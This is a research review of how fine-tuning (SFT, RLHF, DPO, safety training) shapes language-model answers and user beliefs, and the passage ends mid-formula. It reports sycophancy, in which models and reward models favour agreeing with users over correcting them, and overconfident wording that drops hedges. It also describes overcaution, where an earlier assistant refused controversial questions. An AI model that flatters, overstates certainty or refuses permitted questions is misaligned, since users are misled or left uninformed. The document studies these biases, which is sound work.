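# How safety and preference fine-tuning change what language models say and what users learn from them

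## How language models are fine-tuned, and how the effects are traced

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. Its developer first trains it only to predict what comes next in an enormous body of web pages, books and code. The result is a *base model*, which very few people use directly. Before release, the developer trains the model further, on far less data, so that it answers questions, keeps a civil tone and avoids harmful content. This further training is called *fine-tuning* (or post-training in much of the literature), and it produces a *tuned model*. The well-known chatbots all run on tuned models.

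Fine-tuning affects how long an answer is, how sure it sounds, how friendly it is and whether it takes a side. People consult these answers about their health, money and politics, so choices made in training may influence what people believe. This is hard to show, mostly because many other things also shape what a chatbot writes.

### One question through the stages

Take a user who types: "Will warm garlic oil in my ear cure an ear infection?" There is no good evidence that it will, and oil can do harm if the eardrum has a hole in it. (The sample answers to this question are made up; the training steps are real.)

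A base model continues the text it is given. On the web, that sentence might come before a forum post recommending garlic, a nurse's column warning against it, or five more questions from the same FAQ page. Each continuation has some probability, and ten samples from the model could easily include all of them. According to an explainer on fine-tuning from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the base version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as if the question were on an exam. The same model sometimes repeated the myth that cracking one's knuckles leads to arthritis. The training text contains both the myth and its correction, and the wording of the prompt affects which one the model produces.

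*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) gives the model example answers to imitate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the kind of answers they wanted to see, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but only the words of the answer count towards the training objective, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After this stage, the model answers the garlic question, and it does so in the style the example writers favoured. If they tended to open with sympathy and close by recommending a doctor, the model will tend to do the same.

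Models can also write the examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert helped to develop in 2024, uses about a million examples, most of them written by other models such as GPT-4o, so a model can learn the house style of another developer's model. SFT also teaches the model a conversation format, with separate slots for the user's words, the assistant's words and a *system prompt*, which gives the model standing instructions before the conversation starts. A system prompt changes how a model behaves without changing the model itself.

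Next the developer collects *preference data*. The model writes several answers to one prompt and a rater says which is better. Suppose the garlic question yields these two:

- **Answer A:** No. There is no good evidence that it clears an infection, and oil can do harm if your eardrum has a hole. See a doctor if the pain lasts.
- **Answer B:** It's great that you're looking into natural options! Many people find warm garlic oil soothing, and it may well help.

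The record shows which answer a rater preferred, but not why. A rater who knows nothing about garlic oil, for example, has to look it up or go by how the answers read. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their choices also depended on their instructions, which told them to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and that a rater may misjudge what the person who wrote the prompt wanted.

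### The reward model and the RLHF objective

Raters cannot score every answer a model writes in training, so the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. This *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual way to connect such numbers to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

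Here $x$ is the prompt, $A \succ B$ means "the rater prefers A to B", and $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ are the scores of the two answers. The number $e$ is about 2.718, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The chance that the rater prefers A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 88% if A scores two points higher. This chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it.

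Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is $-\log \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. If the rater chose Answer B but the reward model scored A one point higher, the formula gives that choice only a 27% chance. The loss is about 1.31, and the update raises B's score and lowers A's. If B were already one point higher, the loss would be about 0.31 and the update would be smaller.

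The formula assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality. Lambert calls this a useful approximation, which seems fair, but if half the raters strongly prefer a chatty answer and half strongly prefer the alternative, the formula can only score the two equally. Reward models also predict preferences imperfectly. When Ouyang and colleagues trained them on some raters and tested them on others, the models picked the answer the other raters preferred about 70% of the time.

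*Preference optimisation* then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective in essentially this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

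The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. $D$ is the collection of training prompts. The first term, $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$, is the average score of the answers the model writes to those prompts. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one produced by SFT. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from that copy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new model writes. If the model has not moved, the divergence is zero. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily movement is penalized. If Answer B had a probability of 1% at the start and now has 10%, the log ratio is about 2.3, so a penalty of 2.3β is subtracted from the score each time the model writes B.

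The penalty has been part of the method since at least *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and without some restraint the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The smaller β is, the further the language model can move from its starting point to raise its score. When β is small, even a modest difference in score can cause a large change in output.

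Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against the starting model's. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under the Bradley-Terry assumption, DPO has the same optimum as the objective above.

### Safety training

*Safety training* is fine-tuning meant to stop harmful answers. It uses the same methods with different examples and scores. Early safety training often taught models to refuse. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that an earlier assistant from their company, Anthropic, often refused controversial questions. They attribute this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. A model with that habit might answer the garlic question with "I can't give medical advice",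 leaving the user no better informed.

Constitutional AI replaced the human labels for harm with about ten written principles. A model trained only to be helpful first answers a prompt meant to draw out something harmful. The researchers then ask it to criticise and rewrite its answer according to one principle, and repeat this with other principles picked at random. They use the final rewrites to train a base model with SFT. The resulting model produces pairs of answers, and a language model uses the principles to choose between them. Those choices serve as preference data for harmlessness, alongside human choices for helpfulness. In the garlic case, a principle against harmful advice could lead to a rewrite of Answer B that mentions the eardrum.

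Anthropic still uses a written document to train its models. The version it published in January 2026 explains its reasons at length, whereas the earlier one listed standalone principles. Claude models use the document to generate training conversations, example responses and rankings of possible responses, which can be used to train later models.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. It gives each answer to a safety-related prompt a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them. The policies behind the safety score cover topics such as weapons and privacy, and probably not home remedies, but the same arithmetic could apply there. For example, a flat refusal with safety 1 and helpfulness 0.1 scores 0.1. Enthusiastic instructions with safety 0.3 and helpfulness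 0.9 score 0.27, and a frank answer with a warning, with safety 1 and helpfulness 0.8, scores 0.8. Partial help with a caution can therefore score higher than either refusing or complying.

Current recipes use many such steps in sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model family, describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning in which many of the rewards come from automatic checks, such as checks on the answer to a maths problem. No automatic check exists for an answer about garlic oil, but this last stage changes the weights that produce that answer too. Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which developers train several specialist models, sometimes more than ten, and distil them into one. "The effect of fine-tuning" often means the combined effect of all these steps.

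### From training to text, and from text to belief

The claim that fine-tuning changes what people believe requires two things to be true. First, fine-tuning has to change what the model writes. For example, the tuned model might say something about garlic oil that the base model, or a differently tuned model, would seldom have said. Second, the text has to affect the reader, who might become more or less inclined to try the oil, more confident in what they already thought, or more trusting of the chatbot. Either can happen without the other. Training might alter the tone of an answer in a way that readers ignore, and readers might be easily swayed by flattery that no training stage introduced.

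| Kind of study | What the researchers compare or examine | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the training signal | Which features of an answer win in preference data or raise its reward score | Training to text (the pressure on the model, before any change in output) |
| Matched comparison | The same test on a base model and on the tuned model made from it | Training to text |
| Training experiment | Copies of one model that differ in one part of their fine-tuning | Training to text |
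| Formal model | What a reasoner with stated assumptions would conclude from a given source | Text to belief, in theory |
| User experiment | People who receive different answers at random | Text to belief |
| Study of assisted writing | People who write with and without a model's suggestions | Text to belief, and to the person's own prose |
| Observation of deployed systems | Incidents, conversation logs and tests of public chatbots | Either, usually without a control |

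A matched comparison is valuable because it holds pretraining constant. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this design on six base models from four developers. For three of the models, the developers also released checkpoints, or saved copies, after each training stage, so researchers can see at which stage a change appears. Such releases are uncommon. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) attributes slow progress in understanding the effects of each stage to this shortage, and names the OLMo family as a notable exception. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, sorts models by how much outsiders can see: for proprietary models, companies disclose what they choose; for open-weight models, they release the finished parameters but often not the data; and a few fully open projects release data, code and checkpoints.

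Even a matched comparison needs care, because a base model's behaviour depends heavily on its prompt. Raters in Ouyang and colleagues' study preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Some of the apparent effect of training was therefore due to poor prompting of the base model. Comparisons between training stages are also hard to generalise. A change between the SFT and DPO checkpoints shows the effect of one DPO run, with its particular preference data and preceding SFT, and another developer's DPO might have the opposite effect.

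Training experiments are better at isolating how fine-tuning changes a model's answers, and user experiments are better at isolating how those answers affect readers, but they are usually separate projects. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) covers one of each. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to sound warmer and then checked their answers for errors. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people on how an assistant's validation affects them. Two such results can be combined only if the text in the user experiment resembles the text that training produces, in both kind and strength. If the experimental answers flatter far more than an ordinary tuned model does, the estimated effect on belief will be too large.

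Testing both how fine-tuning changes a model's output and how that output changes what users learn is difficult in a single study. A base model may respond to a question about garlic oil with five more FAQ questions, so comparing it with a tuned model would mostly measure whether users got an answer at all. A more useful study would compare tuned models that differ in one part of their training, but researchers would have to train each version and show its output to many people. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, calculated that they needed about 731 participants across five groups to detect a difference of a third of a standard deviation. Ordinary changes of tone may well have smaller effects, which would take even more participants to detect.

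Their study is one of the few that cover both links. It measured 835 people's attitudes on ten political issues before and after they read a neutral text, texts from GPT-4, or texts from one of three successive versions of a single small model. The versions came from SFT on conspiracy websites, then SFT on persuasive arguments, then a variant of DPO. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was much larger, with 76,977 participants and 19 models. It randomly varied both the instructions and the training, so the two effects can be separated. One of its "post-training" methods is a borderline case of fine-tuning, because a reward model picks the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn while the weights of the model that wrote them stay the same. Both studies trained for persuasion, which is quite different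 from the training an ordinary assistant receives.

*PRISM-X* (2026) also compares fine-tuned models with one that was only prompted, with people chatting to all of them side by side. Its outcomes include which model people prefer and how much they would pay for it. These are useful but don't show what participants came to believe.

### Prompts and finished chatbots as evidence

The main mistake is to credit fine-tuning with an effect that something else could have produced. Suppose a researcher uses a system prompt to make a chatbot agreeable, and people who chat with it become more confident that garlic oil works. This is good evidence that what a chatbot writes can affect what people believe, but it is no evidence that preference optimisation makes models agreeable, because this chatbot was instructed to be. Fine-tuning probably does contribute to the model's readiness to follow the instruction,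 but that is a different effect. Similarly, a habit that a system prompt can remove may still have come from training.

Tests of finished chatbots have a different weakness: it is hard to tell from them what caused a response. A response depends on the pretraining text, every stage of fine-tuning, and the instructions and filters around the model. Lambert notes that providers now layer their instructions and may hide the higher layers from users. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* includes a diagram of GPT-5's safety architecture, which shows input analysis, content filtering and post-processing as well as the shaping of the model itself. If a chatbot endorses the garlic oil, the cause might be a preference for pleasing answers, a system prompt that asks for encouragement, or web text that praises garlic. These tests can still show whether the product misleads its users, but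 they are much less useful for deciding what to change in training.

Yuan and colleagues compared two OpenAI products, o3 with refusal training and GPT-5 with the newer method, and acknowledged that these also differ in architecture, data and general ability. They also trained a controlled pair of models in which the safety method was the only intended difference. The two comparisons gave broadly similar patterns, but only the controlled pair can support a claim about the training method, because the product results could be entirely due to GPT-5 being a better model.

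That kind of control is often impossible outside the companies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed in persuasiveness. They attributed the difference to post-training, reasoning that the releases were equal in scale and otherwise the same. This is plausible, but their own list of models gives GPT-4o's parameter count and pretraining data size as unknown, and they describe the developers' methods as opaque. The attribution therefore depends on an assumption about what OpenAI changed between the two releases.

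## What raters and reward models favour

Outsiders seldom know what changed between two releases of a commercial chatbot, but some developers publish their preference datasets and reward models. Outsiders can use these to check whether a compliment or a hedge makes raters more likely to prefer an answer or raises its reward score.

### From scores to outputs

Even a small difference in score can matter a great deal, because of the form that the exact solution to the RLHF objective takes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write it like this:

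$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the model that training would produce if it reached the optimum. Its probability for each answer is the starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. DPO has the same optimum, so the formula applies to both methods.

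Suppose a model initially answers the garlic question with "There's no good evidence that it works" half the time and "It probably won't work" the other half, and the first phrasing scores 0.3 higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters prefer the first phrasing about 57% of the time. But with β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of $e^{0.3/0.1} = e^3$, or about 20, so the model uses it about 95% of the time. The hedged phrasing falls to about 5% of outputs, although raters would choose it 43% of the time. With β = 1, the model's split would match the raters'.

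This is an idealised limit. Real training stops after a finite number of updates and uses only the answers the model happens to write. Real answers also differ in many ways at once, so a feature that raises the score often comes with others that lower it. The formula is still a good reason to take small biases in the training signal seriously.

### Certainty

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) investigated where the overconfident language of 2023 chat models came from. They gave nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models 284 multiple-choice questions with 49 different prompts, 40 of which asked for some expression of certainty (a strengthener) or doubt (a hedge). The models rarely used either unless asked. Excluding the one plain prompt, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a hedge. The most common strengthener, "I am confident", appeared 4,585 times, and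 the most common hedge, "I'm not sure", appeared 2,338 times. Only 53% of the answers with a strengthener were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

They then ran the same prompts on earlier stages of the models. The base models used more hedges than strengtheners, and the RLHF models did the reverse. In the GPT-3 family, the version with only supervised fine-tuning still resembled the base model, which suggests that the reversal happened during RLHF. The LLaMA-2 comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages because its chat models had been through both.

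To see whether the reward could explain this, Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a project that builds public chatbots. They asked for the capital of a country and had the model score different openings to the reply, such as "I think it's". Plain statements got a mean reward of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain statements and hedges implies that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time.

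Real raters are far less one-sided than this reward model. In the four datasets behind it, hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, and strengtheners in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. In direct pairings, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. So the raters mildly disliked hedging but didn't favour certainty itself, and the reward model seems to have exaggerated that dislike. These comparisons don't hold answer quality fixed. Writers may hedge because their answers are poor, so the raters might partly have been reacting to quality.

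The preference for plain statements matters because readers take them as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on 86% of plain openings and 89% of those with strengtheners, but fewer than 10% of those with hedges. A model that learns to drop its hedges may therefore sound certain even without words like "certainly". In a follow-up game with feedback after every question, a group that saw five confident wrong answers early on averaged 86% in the later rounds, when the wording was reliable again, compared with 98% for a group that had seen misplaced hedges instead.

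These findings concern models that are now three years old, and one small reward model, but later tests support the findings about reward models. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, from the same year, reports that reward models used for RLHF favour high stated confidence whatever the quality of the answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant one and the model at the top of a leading benchmark. It compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", keeping the answer the same. When the answer was wrong, all five favoured the direct version, although a sensible reward model would score the hedged one higher. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

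This bias is fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues measured how a reward model's average internal activity differed between hedged and direct answers, and removed that component before the model computed its score. Afterwards the models tended to score direct answers higher on questions where they could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and hedged answers higher where they could not.

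Language models used as judges have a similar bias against hedged answers, and developers increasingly use them in place of human raters. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which a Llama 3 model compared answers from GPT-4o with those from the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers without changing their content.

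### Agreement

Answer B to the garlic question praised the user for "looking into natural options", and it is natural to suspect that raters reward this sort of thing. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports a test on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which gives every feature a weight:

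$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it was not trained on, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same dataset.

Other things being equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. A six-point effect can still change a model's outputs substantially. A 56% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.24. In the idealised limit with β = 0.1, if a model starts out giving two kinds of answer equally often, that difference raises the preferred kind to about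 92% of outputs.

The same researchers also tested agreement against truth, using 266 common misconceptions. The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic answer usually lost to a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it won 45% of the time. The test was deliberately tough, because the researchers had generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. It shows that a very persuasive sycophantic answer can outscore a true one, but gives little evidence of how often a model would write anything so persuasive. Crowdworkers, who had no access to the web, mostly chose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

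Counting agreement in this way is a problem because users are often right. A model should agree with someone who writes that garlic oil won't cure an infection. To separate such cases, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to label each user claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied this to HH-RLHF, to Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and to Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Each figure below is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

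| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in all three datasets leaned towards agreeable answers, but ties were the most common outcome, and much of the lean came from cases where agreement was fine. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that models flatter simply because people reward flattery. However, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreeable answers by a wide margin when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, which is where users most need disagreement. One plausible reason is that these voters were judging answers to their own prompts, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only imagined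 being the user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that even harmless data can lead a reward model to favour agreement with false claims. If most of the claims in a dataset are true, answers that agree with them win because they are correct, but the reward model may learn that agreement itself is good.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Stylistic features tend to occur together. Long answers are more likely to contain lists, and may also be more thorough, so a correlation between length and reward is weak evidence that length itself raises the reward. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add a feature such as jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites avoids a confound, because both carry any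 traces rewriting leaves. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

The models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People liked lists nearly as much, so lists caused little disagreement. But for jargon and vagueness, the models went against the human majority on more than half of the pairs. A vague answer here makes many broad claims and no specific ones, for example "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health". Across all five features and the models tested, the disagreement rate averaged 39.4%.

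People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it about as often. But the reward models disagreed with people on about 40% of the individual pairs, so similar averages can hide many errors about when people welcome flattery. Three commercial language models acting as judges did worse, choosing the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time.

The training data partly explains this. In a Skywork sample, when only one of two answers used a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. A reward model can learn such an imbalance and give it far too much weight. On the constructed pairs, the features' average correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices, so people slightly disliked features that the model clearly favoured. The pairs were all in English and one turn long. The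 contrast may also be inflated, because a feature exaggerated by rewriting may annoy people more than it would in an ordinary answer.

These biases also vary between reward models. When Fein and colleagues padded correct maths answers from about 170 words to nearly 480, the older OpenAssistant model scored the padded version higher, but several newer models scored it lower. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected, so that the models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. An audit from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward model trained today favours or penalises length.

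### Familiar wording

A subtler bias concerns how ordinary an answer sounds. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and tend to believe it more readily. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in preference data *typicality bias*. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

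where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that depends only on the prompt, and $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures how predictable the answer is to a base model. If α is above zero, raters give extra credit for predictability. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

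The noise term drops out because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. This leaves the starting probability raised to a power greater than one, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer. Take two equally good answers that start at 60% and 40%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the split becomes 69 to 31. If α is five times β, the exponent is 6 and the more typical answer gets 92%, even if nobody thinks it is better.

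To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness separately from its overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more predictable answer got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to, and they estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when it was clearly more predictable than the other answer than when it was clearly less predictable (one standard deviation above or below the mean difference). In four other datasets, the chosen answer was more predictable in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model.

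Some of the measured "bias" may be good judgment, because equally correct answers can differ in quality, and a clear, well-organised answer may be both more predictable and more helpful. The estimates of α also use the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so putting 0.57 into the exponent cannot be relied on to give an accurate forecast. Nor can an answer's predictability alone show how varied a model's outputs will be in practice, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the human text they are supposed to match.

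### Politics

Preference data mixes many aims, so a political slant in a reward model could come from the raters' opinions, their ideas about harm, or something else. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tried to remove the influence of raters' opinions. They first tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, which GPT-3.5 had written to be similar in style and length. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

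Next they trained reward models solely to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets: science questions, facts about entities in Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and 4,000 simple statements generated by language models. They used three sizes of base model, which made 12 combinations. In 11 of them, the left-leaning statements again scored higher on average, and the difference usually grew with model size.

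The lean to the left might come from the topics or the data, so it doesn't show that truth leans left or that teaching a model the truth makes it partisan. For example, a model that has learned some science may favour the left-leaning statement in a pair about climate change because that statement fits the science better. The results by topic partly fit this explanation. The models clearly leaned left on renewable energy, but they leaned left most strongly on labour unions, which is harder to explain by science, and they favoured the right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty. Because the lean varied by topic, a different mix of topics would have produced a different average.

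Fulay and colleagues anticipated part of the objection by searching the four datasets for political content and removing it before training. It made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. They also checked whether superficial wording could be responsible, for example if words like "not" were common in both false statements and right-leaning ones. A simple model that counted three-word sequences reproduced the slant on the generated facts, but its results had no clear relationship to the slant on the other three datasets. The source of most of the slant is therefore unexplained. They could not rule out the base model, since all 12 combinations started from the same family, Pythia.

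### Values from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model to output scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the original model remains after this training. They tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. For questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible answer.

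The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The pattern reversed on questions about the *worst* thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a preference for certain words. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words before any fine-tuning.

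Those ten reward models had different training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from a Llama and a Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off without closing. With more data, about 100,000 preference pairs, it mostly disappeared, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training. The experiment tested one-word answers rather than paragraphs of advice, and covered only one contrast in values, so it doesn't show that the political slant Fulay and colleagues reported came from Pythia, though it makes this a serious possibility.

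In the formula for the optimum, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and the reward $r$ is supposed to represent human preferences. If the reward model comes from the same base model, pretraining affects both factors, and some of what appears to be the raters' preferences comes from the base model.

### From the reward score to the released model

These audits cannot establish what a released model will write. A reward model might penalise a phrase that the language model never uses, or it might favour flattery but penalise more heavily the errors that always accompany it. Later training stages can also undo the effects of earlier ones, and commercial developers may use reward models that are very different from the public ones.

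*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports two uses of Claude 2's preference model that had opposite results. In the first, an earlier Claude model wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt and the preference model picked the best. The more answers it had to choose from, the less often its choice repeated a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong author of a poem. In the second, researchers tracked Claude 2 through its reinforcement learning, and it repeated such mistakes more often as training went on. The two procedures differed in their prompts and in how they optimised the score, and these differences were enough to reverse the effect. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

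Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether bias in a language-model judge carries over to models trained on its scores. They searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that made the judge favour sycophantic answers when its scoring instructions emphasised them. They then trained copies of a small Llama model on the judge's scores, using instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised versions agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to increase sycophancy. When they chose values at random, some made the model more sycophantic and others less.

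## Base and tuned models compared: wording, variety and stated certainty

Reward scores indicate how training is likely to change a model. To find out how much it has changed, researchers have to compare its writing before and after fine-tuning.

### Which words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models one token at a time. They had a tuned model answer a question, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far, and noted how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's next token.

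Over 1,000 questions, the token that the Llama 2 chat model produced was also the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Results were similar for two other pairs of models in which the tuned version had been through only supervised fine-tuning. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic: openings such as "Thank" and "Great", words that introduce a list, "However", "sorry", and the "Remember" that begins a closing caution. Words that carried facts usually matched. The tuned and base models differed less as an answer went on.

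Lin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge in an answer comes mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant. In a second experiment, which supports this conclusion, they prompted base models with a short set of instructions and three example answers in a chatbot's style. On their tests, the prompted base models matched or beat some fine-tuned versions of the same models.

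I̶t would be a mistake to infer that the effect on readers is small.

In a 300-token answer, 8% is about 24 tokens, and each of them affects what comes after it. The test understates this effect because the base model was always given the tuned model's earlier words. If an answer about garlic oil begins with "No", a base model will probably give reasons against it, whereas testimonials are more likely after "Many people". Both continuations draw on pretraining, but fine-tuning influences which one the user gets. The percentages are also dated, since they come from small 2023 models that had much less reinforcement learning than current ones.

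### Variety within and across prompts

Lin and colleagues looked only at the most probable answer, so their method can't show how many different answers a model would give. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured this in two ways. Let $O_i$ be a set of answers that a model $\pi$ gives to prompt $i$, and let $D$ be any score for how varied a set of texts is. Then, for $N$ prompts,

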